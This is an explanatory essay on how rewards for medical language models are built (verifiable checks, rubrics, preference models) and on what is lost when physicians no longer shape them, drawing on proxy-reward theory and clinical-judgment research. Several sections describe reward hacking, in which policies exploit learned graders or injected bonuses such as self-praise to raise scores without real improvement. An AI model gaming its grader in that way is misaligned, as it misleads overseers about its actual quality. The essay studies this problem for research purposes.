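# What is lost when domain experts are removed from the reward loop

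## How models are rewarded and where experts enter

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, when the model can already write fluent answers. The model answers many questions, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Specialists call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing an answer to any question. What the policy gets good at depends on what the reward measures. In medicine and law, physicians and lawyers are best placed to tell a good answer from a bad one, and developers have to decide how much of the scoring to leave to them.

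Experts cannot grade every answer in a large training run. DeepSeek-AI trained one of the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) for 10,400 steps with 512 answers a step, or about 5.3 million answers to problems in mathematics, coding and the sciences. If a physician spent two minutes on each of that many medical answers, the reading would take some 177,000 hours, or nearly ninety working years. So in a run of this size a program assigns the rewards, and an expert's judgment reaches the model only through material that the expert prepared beforehand or checks separately. The program's score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality people want and can differ from it. What is lost when experts leave the loop depends on whether they stop preparing material, checking it, or both.

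### From a score to a change in the model

Many of the medical training runs use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of answers: 64 in that work, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each answer gets its reward. The algorithm then compares the answers only with one another, by computing for each an "advantage":

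advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two of them correct. The correct ones earn 1 and the other six earn 0, so the average is 0.25. The squared distance from that average is 0.5625 for each correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The mean of these eight squared distances is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) also divides by eight in its formula, but software that divides by seven gets +1.62 and −0.54. The training program raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, in proportion to their advantages. A cap limits how much any one answer can contribute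 to a single update, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a fixed earlier version of itself.

When all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes almost nothing to the training signal (*RePO*, 2025). A grader that cannot distinguish careful answers from careless ones therefore does not train the policy to produce careful ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale. If six answers score 0.80 and two score 0.81, the advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73, as if two had been right and six wrong. If a grader scores every answer too high by the same amount, subtracting the average removes the error. But a slight bias toward some answers, such as longer ones, can do a good deal of harm.

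In the ordinary version of the method, every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so if an answer scores well overall but contains one dangerous sentence, training reinforces that sentence too.

### Three sources of reward

The formula is indifferent to where the rewards come from. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names three families of method, which differ in the source: verifiable rewards, rubrics and human feedback. One invented case will do for all of them. A woman of 68 takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. A clinic has just prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, for a bladder infection. She asks whether she can take the two together. (The antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, so the danger is bleeding.)

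A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check. To use one here, somebody has to turn the case into an exam question: which effect is most likely, (A) none, (B) weaker action of warfarin, (C) stronger action and a risk of bleeding, or (D) high blood sugar? The correct answer is C. A few lines of code extract the policy's final letter and return 1 for C and 0 for anything else. This check takes little compute and is hard to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* relied on such checks for its reasoning problems and avoided learned graders there, because its developers had seen policies exploit them through reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the quality wanted stays flat or falls. But the check scores only the final letter, so an answer that picks C and then tells the woman to stop her warfarin for a week earns the full reward.

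The second source is a rubric, a list of written criteria, usually weighted, together with a language model that decides whether an answer meets each one. A model in that role is an LLM judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the sum of all the weights. They set the weights by category: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric for the warfarin case might run:

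| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | met | met |
| Advises a clotting test within a few days | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding to watch for | 0.3 | met | met |
| Avoids telling her to stop warfarin on her own | 0.9 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

The answer that exposes the woman to a stroke scores slightly below the one that omits a blood test. If the last weight is raised from 0.9 to 3, the rewards become 0.86 and 0.40. Whoever chooses the weights is making a clinical judgment, even if they aren't a clinician. Wording also matters. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that rubrics are ordinary prose and can be ambiguous, and that phrasing and format can shift a judge's scores.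 Gunjal and colleagues note that the answer key is the smallest possible rubric, with a single criterion and a weight of one. They also tried a looser version, in which the judge receives the whole list and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. The judge then decides how much each criterion counts, so the designer doesn't have to choose numerical weights.

The third source is pairwise comparison. Physicians read two answers side by side and mark the better one. They don't need to give a reason or have a rule in mind. Developers collect thousands of these verdicts and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the physician prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean 50 percent, a lead of 1 means about 73 percent, and a lead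 of 2 means about 88 percent. Once trained, the reward model scores new answers without a physician. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this procedure famous with OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The human feedback came from 40 contractors chosen by a screening test rather than for domain expertise, and the paper reports that the resulting model reflected that particular group's preferences.

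Real systems mix sources of reward. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model from Alibaba that trained first on checkable tasks. A program marked 27,000 exam questions by exact match and 16,000 diagnosis problems by matching standard disease codes, with a model handling synonyms and incomplete labels in the diagnosis problems. A later stage added reward models for honesty, helpfulness and consistency.

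### Where an expert can take part

Experts can write the reference answer, write the grading criteria, grade answers, validate the automated grader, or audit the trained model. A design is called "clinician-in-the-loop" when clinicians write, edit, grade or audit whatever determines the reward. The term covers anything from a panel of a hundred physicians to one physician who briefly checks a spreadsheet.

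A verifiable reward compares a model's output with a reference answer. For QuarkMed's reasoning tasks, a strong model proposed labels, the pipeline flagged discrepancies, and medical experts corrected them. Removing experts entirely from this step would mean that a model writes the reference answer and no clinician reads it. In practice, the distinction between expert and model supervision is often unclear. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, treat reference answers as proxies for expert supervision, but say that either experts or stronger language models may have written them.

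Most medical rewards called "annotation-free" still depend on experts, because the term means only that training needs no new expert labels. A program can test computer code by running it, but medical advice has no comparable test, so an inexpensive check has to compare the answer with something a qualified person has already settled, usually an exam key. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (Berger, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) describes the widely used MedQA collection as questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Committees of physicians and medical-school scientists write that examination. More recently, in *InfiMed2*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a model for medical text and images whose training includes verifiable rewards. They rewrote the explanations attached to 176,948 existing questions and used the questions' reference answers to decide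 which rewrites to keep. A disease code in a patient's record likewise reflects a clinician's decision. The experts in these designs did their work years earlier, for another purpose, and developers now use it at little or no cost. When such a reward succeeds in an experiment, the result is therefore evidence about training without new expert labels, but it is little evidence about training without experts.

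Projects differ in how much expert work goes into their rubrics. For each pair of answers in *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians voted on the better one. A language model drafted criteria to fit the majority's verdict, a physician revised the draft, and an independent physician audited the revision. A rubric passed only if both physicians agreed, which took 1.34 rounds on average. The project produced 7,034 rubrics with 111 physicians. Experts did less in *ConRub-Med* (2026), where models wrote the criteria and two experts rated the quality of a sample of 272. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question from the reference answer, with no physician involved. Experts are removed completely when the model also has no expert-written reference to work from.

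At the third point, grading, the expert judges the model's answers. For *Zhongjing* (2023), an early Chinese medical model, six medical postgraduates or practising physicians ranked the model's answers, and the 20,000 sentences they ranked were used to train the reward model. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes collecting such judgments as a by-product of care. Each time a clinician accepts, edits or overrides an AI system's recommendation, the record would become a preference pair, and pairs from more capable clinicians would count for more. Without experts, lay annotators or a model judge the answers. For general, non-medical questions, *DeepSeek-R1* used another DeepSeek model, which judged each of the 66,000 preference pairs four times with the order of the answers shuffled.

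Validating the grader is a smaller job. Experts grade a sample of answers that the LLM judge has also graded, and someone compares the two sets of grades. If nobody does this, the judge's errors pass into the reward unmeasured. The same holds if the judge is compared only with another model, which may well make the same mistakes.

The last of the five is an audit of the trained model, in which experts read what it writes. Only this audit can catch a policy that has learned to exploit its grader. A benchmark score usually replaces it, but that score may not be independent of the training. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned the rewards during training and also graded the policies afterwards. Physicians had written the criteria for the final test, so it did include expert judgment, but any quirk in GPT-4o-mini's grading could raise both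 the training reward and the test score.

### HealthBench and the measures of agreement

That final test was HealthBench, which recurs throughout the research on medical rewards. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians and released it in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations between a language model and a user, who may be a patient or a health professional. For each conversation, physicians wrote specific criteria for what a good reply should contain or avoid, each worth a number of points. Another 34 "consensus" criteria apply across many conversations. One of them covers referring a person to emergency care when necessary.

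*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, graded 3,474 summaries against HealthBench's rubrics. This involved 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary and a range from 2 to 48, and about 30 percent of them described content to avoid. Only 6,152 were consensus criteria, and the other 85 percent were conversation-specific. HealthBench comes with 60,896 physician grades for testing an automated grader, but all of them concern consensus criteria. A grader's measured agreement with physicians on HealthBench therefore applies only to the criteria that are general enough to reuse.

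HealthBench is also used for training. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and held back another 1,000 for testing.

Studies report agreement between graders in three main ways. Cohen's kappa is the share of cases on which two graders agree, corrected for chance so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. F1 is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of a grader's "met" marks that are correct, and the share of truly "met" cases that the grader marks as "met".

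Each of these measures can mislead a reader or correct a misleading impression. Two graders who each mark 90 percent of criteria as met might agree on 88 percent of all criteria. They would agree on 82 percent if they assigned marks at random in those proportions, so kappa is only 0.33. Correlation ignores a constant error, so a judge that always gives two points more than the physician correlates perfectly with the physician. If 90 percent of criteria are truly met, a grader that marks every criterion as met gets an F1 of 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* therefore uses macro-F1, the plain average of the two, which would be about 0.47 in this example.

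### What companies pay for now

The companies that build these models still pay experts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on a Chinese news portal, gives a plausible explanation. Models improved quickly at programming because a computer can test code, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. To create such tests, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what counts as good work. One worker, recruited to write copy, joined a project on which several hundred people invented users' questions, wrote the ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours and then went to a reviewer.

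Her employer was Mercor, a San Francisco start-up whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports a top advertised rate of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, compared with $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Such platforms also place doctors. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British company that supplies people for this kind of work.

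The attorney's $400 an hour is a ceiling. Mercor's daily total works out at roughly $133 per contractor, or twenty minutes' pay at that rate, so most of its contractors must earn far less an hour or work very short days. *The AI Training Rate Card*, AITraining.jobs' tally of advertisements on public job boards, groups law, medicine and finance together. On 4 December 2026 it showed rates for the group running from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. These are offers from recruiters and intermediaries, and they establish that AI companies still buy expert judgment in quantity, but not whether the models are better for it.

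## What theory says about rewards that leave something out

Whether expert judgment is worth what companies pay for it depends partly on what happens to qualities the reward leaves out. Economists first studied this question in employees. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer pays for the tasks it can measure, workers shift effort away from those it can't. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the same idea to machines and shows when leaving something out of the reward is merely wasteful and when it is disastrous.

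### Two qualities and one budget

In the model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot has no other information about what the human wants, and it acts to increase the proxy for as long as it can.

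The first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them were still above that value. The robot could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and use the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

The harm from leaving a quality out of the reward depends on how bad the outcome is when that quality falls to its minimum. If two qualities, a and b, share a budget, a + b = 1, and the proxy rewards only a, the robot moves the whole budget into a. The table shows the human's utility as the budget shifts, under two different utility functions.

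| b remaining | √a + √b | ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the best split) | 1.41 | −1.39 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | −2.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.09 | −4.62 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01 | −9.21 |
| 0 | 1.00 | no lower limit |

With square roots, plenty of a makes up for most of the missing b, and the human never loses more than 0.41, or 29 percent of the best result. With logarithms, the loss has no limit. This is partly a matter of scale, because ln a + ln b ranks outcomes exactly as the product a × b does, and the product only falls from 0.25 to 0. But 0 is the worst value the product can take, and no amount of a can raise it when b is zero, so in that sense b is essential. In the warfarin case, a warm tone is probably like b with square roots, and keeping the woman from stopping her warfarin is closer to b with logarithms.

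The second theorem gives the general condition, which concerns the set of feasible states that reach a given level of utility. If this set is compact for every level (roughly, if moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad), then utility eventually falls below any given level under every incomplete proxy, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for every level, the guarantee fails. The logarithmic case meets the condition once a and b are themselves on a log scale. In the square-root case, utility does not fall indefinitely because b stops at zero, where utility is still 1.

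Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but include only two of the four in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, their utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point.

### Correcting the proxy along the way

If the square-root example starts at a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, utility is initially 1.34. As the robot moves resources into a, utility rises to 1.41 at the even split, falls back to 1.34 when a reaches 0.8, and ends at 1. The incomplete proxy is a good guide until the even split. This matters for the argument about experts because a human who checked at that point and stopped the robot would keep the whole gain.

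Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this as a theorem. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the shared resource that increase uses. If the proxy includes the attributes that are currently most sensitive, then any change near the current state that raises the proxy also raises utility. The human then ranks the attributes again and issues a new proxy. Each round increases utility until the most sensitive attribute left out of the proxy is as sensitive as those in it.

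The guarantee requires that the robot not waste resources. If it might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the human's best policy is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. The human must also check again before the robot has moved far, and must rank the sensitivities correctly each time. In medicine, a physician would have to do this ranking, but that is much less work than listing everything that makes an answer good, because the physician only has to read the current answers and recognise which neglected quality now matters most. The theorem assumes that the human sees the whole state and makes no mistakes. It does not specify a schedule of checks, so practical audit designs have to set one.

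Another remedy is to build a robot that doesn't change any attribute its proxy reward leaves out. Gains in a suitable proxy are then gains in utility, but it is hard to build a robot that avoids changing things nobody has listed. If both remedies are used, the process converges on the best feasible state.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

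"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy while being worth less to the owner.

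That reassurance disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen. It earns 2 on the proxy and 2 in truth. Another always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. It earns 1.9 on the proxy and 2.9 in truth, so the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing, and a policy that acts at random can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction. If two such sums never disagree about whether a shift is an improvement, they must rank all policies identically, unless one of the rewards is the same for everything. Apart from that exception, the only unhackable proxy is one that orders policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that already score near the top of the proxy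 doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the developer's proxy need not be one.

Language models generate words partly at random, so the strict result applies to them. A rubric from the best physicians in the world fails this standard, as does one from a carelessly written program, and the theorem does not measure how much better the physicians' rubric is. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They advise limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating the trained policy before deploying it.

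*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a standard that a real proxy could meet. It assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and counts a result as hacking only if it is worse than the starting policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind. With a correlation of r and rewards on a standard scale, the true improvement is at least r times the proxy's gain, minus √(1 − r²) times a term that grows with the policy's distance from the starting policy. The two multipliers are 0.95 and 0.31 at r = 0.95. At r = 0.6 they are 0.6 and 0.8, and a modest move from the starting policy can reduce the guaranteed improvement to zero.

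These proofs measure distance with the chi-squared divergence, which is large when a rare behaviour becomes common. If a phrase goes from appearing in 40 percent of answers to 50 percent, the divergence is 0.04. If it goes from 1 percent to 50 percent, the divergence is 24. Language-model training usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which is 0.02 and 1.6 for the same two changes, so the proofs do not carry over directly.

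Someone also has to estimate r, which for medical advice means having physicians grade a sample of the starting model's answers. Feedback can be used to improve the proxy as well as to measure it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable in the weaker sense.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

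The best-documented medical case of a wrong proxy comes from commercial software that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The case doesn't involve reinforcement learning. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used program's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the extra help and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

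At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The program didn't use race, and it accurately predicted the next year's medical costs, as it was designed to do. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than white patients', because they received less care. Using cost as a proxy for medical need left out needs that didn't lead to spending, and comparing predicted costs with actual costs could not have revealed this.

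Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors that differed only in their label, the quantity that a program learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent of patients when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The top group from the predictor trained on chronic conditions accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs and 14.8 percent of chronic conditions, compared with 16.5 percent and 10.5 percent for the top group from the predictor trained on total cost. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

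Doctors in this system reviewed patients after the score had sorted them. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent in a random draw among patients with the same scores, and 26.9 percent if those with the most predicted conditions had been picked at each score. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors' judgment does not fully explain the result, but their review recovered little of what a better label recovered. Finding the better label need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returned to this case and compared the candidate labels on 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available.

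### Short training runs near the starting point

NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but its meta-reviewer doubted whether the results apply to real systems. Several of the paper's assumptions fail for a language model trained for a few hundred steps with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The robot in the theorem has no information about the human's wishes beyond the proxy, whereas a language model begins with habits from its earlier training, many of them good. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this by letting the system act partly on the proxy and partly on the true objective. If the two count equally in the square-root example, and the proxy puts a weight of 1 on a, the system settles at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, with a utility of 1.34 against a best possible 1.41. Logarithms fall outside their formal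 assumptions, but the same weights would give b a third of the budget and a utility of −1.50 against a best of −1.39, which is far from disastrous. Wang and Huang conclude that omitted qualities always receive too little effort compared with the ideal allocation, but a model can fall short in this sense and still be better than it was before training.

The shared budget is only partly realistic. An answer of limited length has room for only so many warnings, but improving one skill can also improve another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) sets out the economists' distinction between substitutes, where effort on one task makes the other harder, and complements, where it makes the other easier. A model that learns why the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect may also get better at advice that no criterion covers.

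The GRPO formula suggests when this will happen, because it raises the probability of whatever the higher-scoring answers in a group have in common. If those answers also tend to be more careful, the model becomes more careful even though nobody measures care, and if they tend to be less careful, it becomes less so. The direction depends on the model and the questions, and only someone who can recognise care can determine it.

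Medicine satisfies the assumption about floors, since some omissions can kill a patient. The remaining question is whether a short run stops in time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with GRPO on rubric scores plus a deliberate bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. This reward had something wrong added rather than something left out, but the experiment still tests whether a short run and a drift penalty are enough protection. The model never exploited the bonus in two of eight settings. In the other six, it began to do so between steps 68 and 478. Features that had accompanied good answers early in training tended to take hold sooner, as the GRPO formula would suggest.

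The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised that to 47.4. Two of the three exploited HealthBench runs finished at 44.4 and 43.2, and the third, which rewarded self-praise, finished at 36.1. A developer who compared each model only with its starting point would have caught the problem in the third run but counted the other two as successes.

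## What experts know but do not write down

Wang and colleagues deliberately put the flaws in their rewards, so they knew where to look for the damage. A developer who trains on physicians' written criteria seldom knows what the physicians left out, and often the physicians don't know either. Part of their skill is tacit. They recognise a good or a dangerous answer when they read it, but they have never explained how, or can't. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summarised the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but few could write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

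An answer key or rubric contains only what somebody managed to write down, while a pairwise comparison can record a judgment without a stated reason. If experts' tacit judgment is accurate, replacing their verdicts with their written criteria loses something even when the criteria are excellent. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether such judgment is accurate.

### Getting rules out of experts

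Programmers ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they began to build expert systems, programs that reason from rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on serious bacterial infections, needed several hundred rules, which its builders got from physicians slowly, case by case. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called getting knowledge from experts the field's bottleneck.

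*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. When researchers stopped asking for general rules and asked about particular incidents, the nurses were able to identify the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became a training course.

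The nurses could put their tacit knowledge into words, but only when skilled interviewers asked them about real cases. A physician who lists what a good answer should contain is using a method closer to the one that failed with the nurses.

Experts also have a great deal of knowledge to extract. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board. No rubric could hold that many, although a rubric for one question needs only the few relevant to it. In medicine, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched physicians work through simulated cases in the 1970s. They found that stronger and weaker diagnosticians used much the same method, forming a few hypotheses early and testing them. They also found that success on one case did little to predict success on the next, which became known as case specificity. Elstein and Schwarz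 (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, attribute diagnostic skill more to knowledge of the particular problem than to any general strategy. If they are right, criteria written for a single conversation, like most of those in HealthBench, can capture far more of a physician's skill than criteria meant to apply to every conversation.

The most direct evidence on unexplained clinical judgment concerns doctors' "gut feeling" that a child is seriously ill. Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues studied 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders. The doctors judged 3,369 of them not to be severely ill, but six of these later went to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had also recorded whether they felt something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported that acting on this feeling would have caught two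 of the six and raised 44 false alarms. So 1 in 23 of the children who gave doctors this feeling had a serious infection, compared with about 1 in 560 of all 3,369.

Two children are weak evidence for a theory of expertise, and other results count against it. According to HealthDay's *Doctors' Intuition May Be Key to Spotting Infections in Kids*, the feeling was no more diagnostic in experienced doctors than in inexperienced ones, which is surprising if the feeling comes from years of practice. In a hospital study, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, the feeling was of limited use in predicting serious bacterial infection, especially when junior doctors reported it. A sense of reassurance, however, did predict that a child had no such infection.

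The largest of these studies, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, covered 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections at 244 English practices. Gut feeling was associated with signs that could go on a checklist, such as wheezing, pallor, fast breathing and a crackling sound in the chest. Once the researchers adjusted for such factors, gut feeling no longer predicted whether the child would come back with a worsening illness. Much of what feels inexplicable to a doctor may be a quick summary of signs that a good checklist would include.

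### Judgments that criteria tend to miss

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes thirty tasks of the kind that large American law firms bill for. Considered alongside ordinary medical questions, these tasks suggest six judgments that an expert can easily make when reading an answer but can't easily write into a rubric beforehand.

An expert can tell which point matters most. Suppose the woman on warfarin mentions in passing that her stools have turned black. She may be bleeding internally, so the answer should focus on getting her to hospital. A reply that explains the drug interaction well but doesn't mention the black stools until its fifth bullet point could meet every criterion and still fail her. In one of the legal tasks, a lawyer searches a services contract for provisions that a change in the company's ownership would trigger. If one clause would let the largest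 customer terminate, it belongs in the first sentence. Most criteria measure whether a point is present rather than how prominent it is.

Rubrics mostly give points for what an answer includes, so it is harder for them to reward leaving something out. A physician who prescribes a statin to an anxious patient won't recite every rare side effect in the leaflet, because the patient might then not take the drug. A lawyer objecting to the other side's document requests drops the weak objections, because they would try the judge's patience and make the strong ones look weaker. A rubric can penalise unwanted content, but only if its author foresees it.

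Sometimes the question lacks a fact that the answer depends on. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child and doesn't mention the child's weight. A client wants to change an arrangement with a manufacturer after federal health officials have issued a favourable advisory opinion on it. The opinion covers only the arrangement the client described, so a careful lawyer asks what the client told the officials. Whoever writes the rubric starts from the same incomplete question and may assume the missing fact without noticing.

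Some errors make the rest of an answer irrelevant. Patients take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and some have died after taking it every day. An answer that has "daily" instead of "weekly" is worse than no answer, even if everything else is right, yet under additive scoring it may lose only one criterion out of twelve. The same is true of a lawyer's survey of how courts treat motions to exclude evidence if it is otherwise good but gives the wrong filing deadline for the client's court.

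Experts can also tell when an unusual answer is defensible. A physician would normally choose a different antibiotic for the woman on warfarin. But if she is allergic to the alternatives, her physician might keep the prescription, lower the warfarin dose and test her blood within days. A lawyer answering a request for judgment without a trial may concede two points to make the third harder to dismiss. Under a rubric that gives a point for each rebuttal, the concessions would count as omissions. Law examiners know this problem well because their questions can have several good answers.

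Finally, an expert knows how firmly to answer. "See your doctor" is nearly always safe advice but often useless. When a parent describes a barking cough at night, a physician will say that it is probably croup, what to do now, and which signs mean calling an ambulance. Another of the legal tasks is to tabulate the risks that a deal will trigger a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises one investor any better terms that another receives. A lawyer who marks every row "moderate risk" has told the client nothing useful. A criterion such as "expresses appropriate uncertainty" leaves the grader to decide how much uncertainty is appropriate, and even the physicians who graded HealthBench answers did not always agree.

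An expert who has seen one of these failures can usually write a criterion for it. Rubrics don't reliably catch failures nobody has seen yet, and a policy in training can keep producing new ones.

### Where simple formulas beat experts

All this assumes that experts' unexplained judgments are good, and there is strong evidence that many aren't. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways to make a prediction from a set of facts. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method a formula combines them. In 1954, Meehl had reviewed about twenty comparisons of the two methods. The formula was more accurate in almost every one, though it used only part of the information the clinicians had.

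Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), gathered 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. By Kahneman and Klein's tally, the formula did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. The tasks included diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders and predicting suicide attempts.

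The formula does not have to be good. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared human judges with several ways of weighting the same information. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes.

| Prediction | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
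|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades, by 80 students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by 41 students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

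Dawes randomised only the size of the weights, making sure that each variable still pushed the prediction in the right direction. The last column shows how the fitted weights performed on new cases. Professionals made the judgments only in the first and last rows, and the committee's figure rests on 23 students. Still, adding up standardised scores with equal weights did better than the judges every time.

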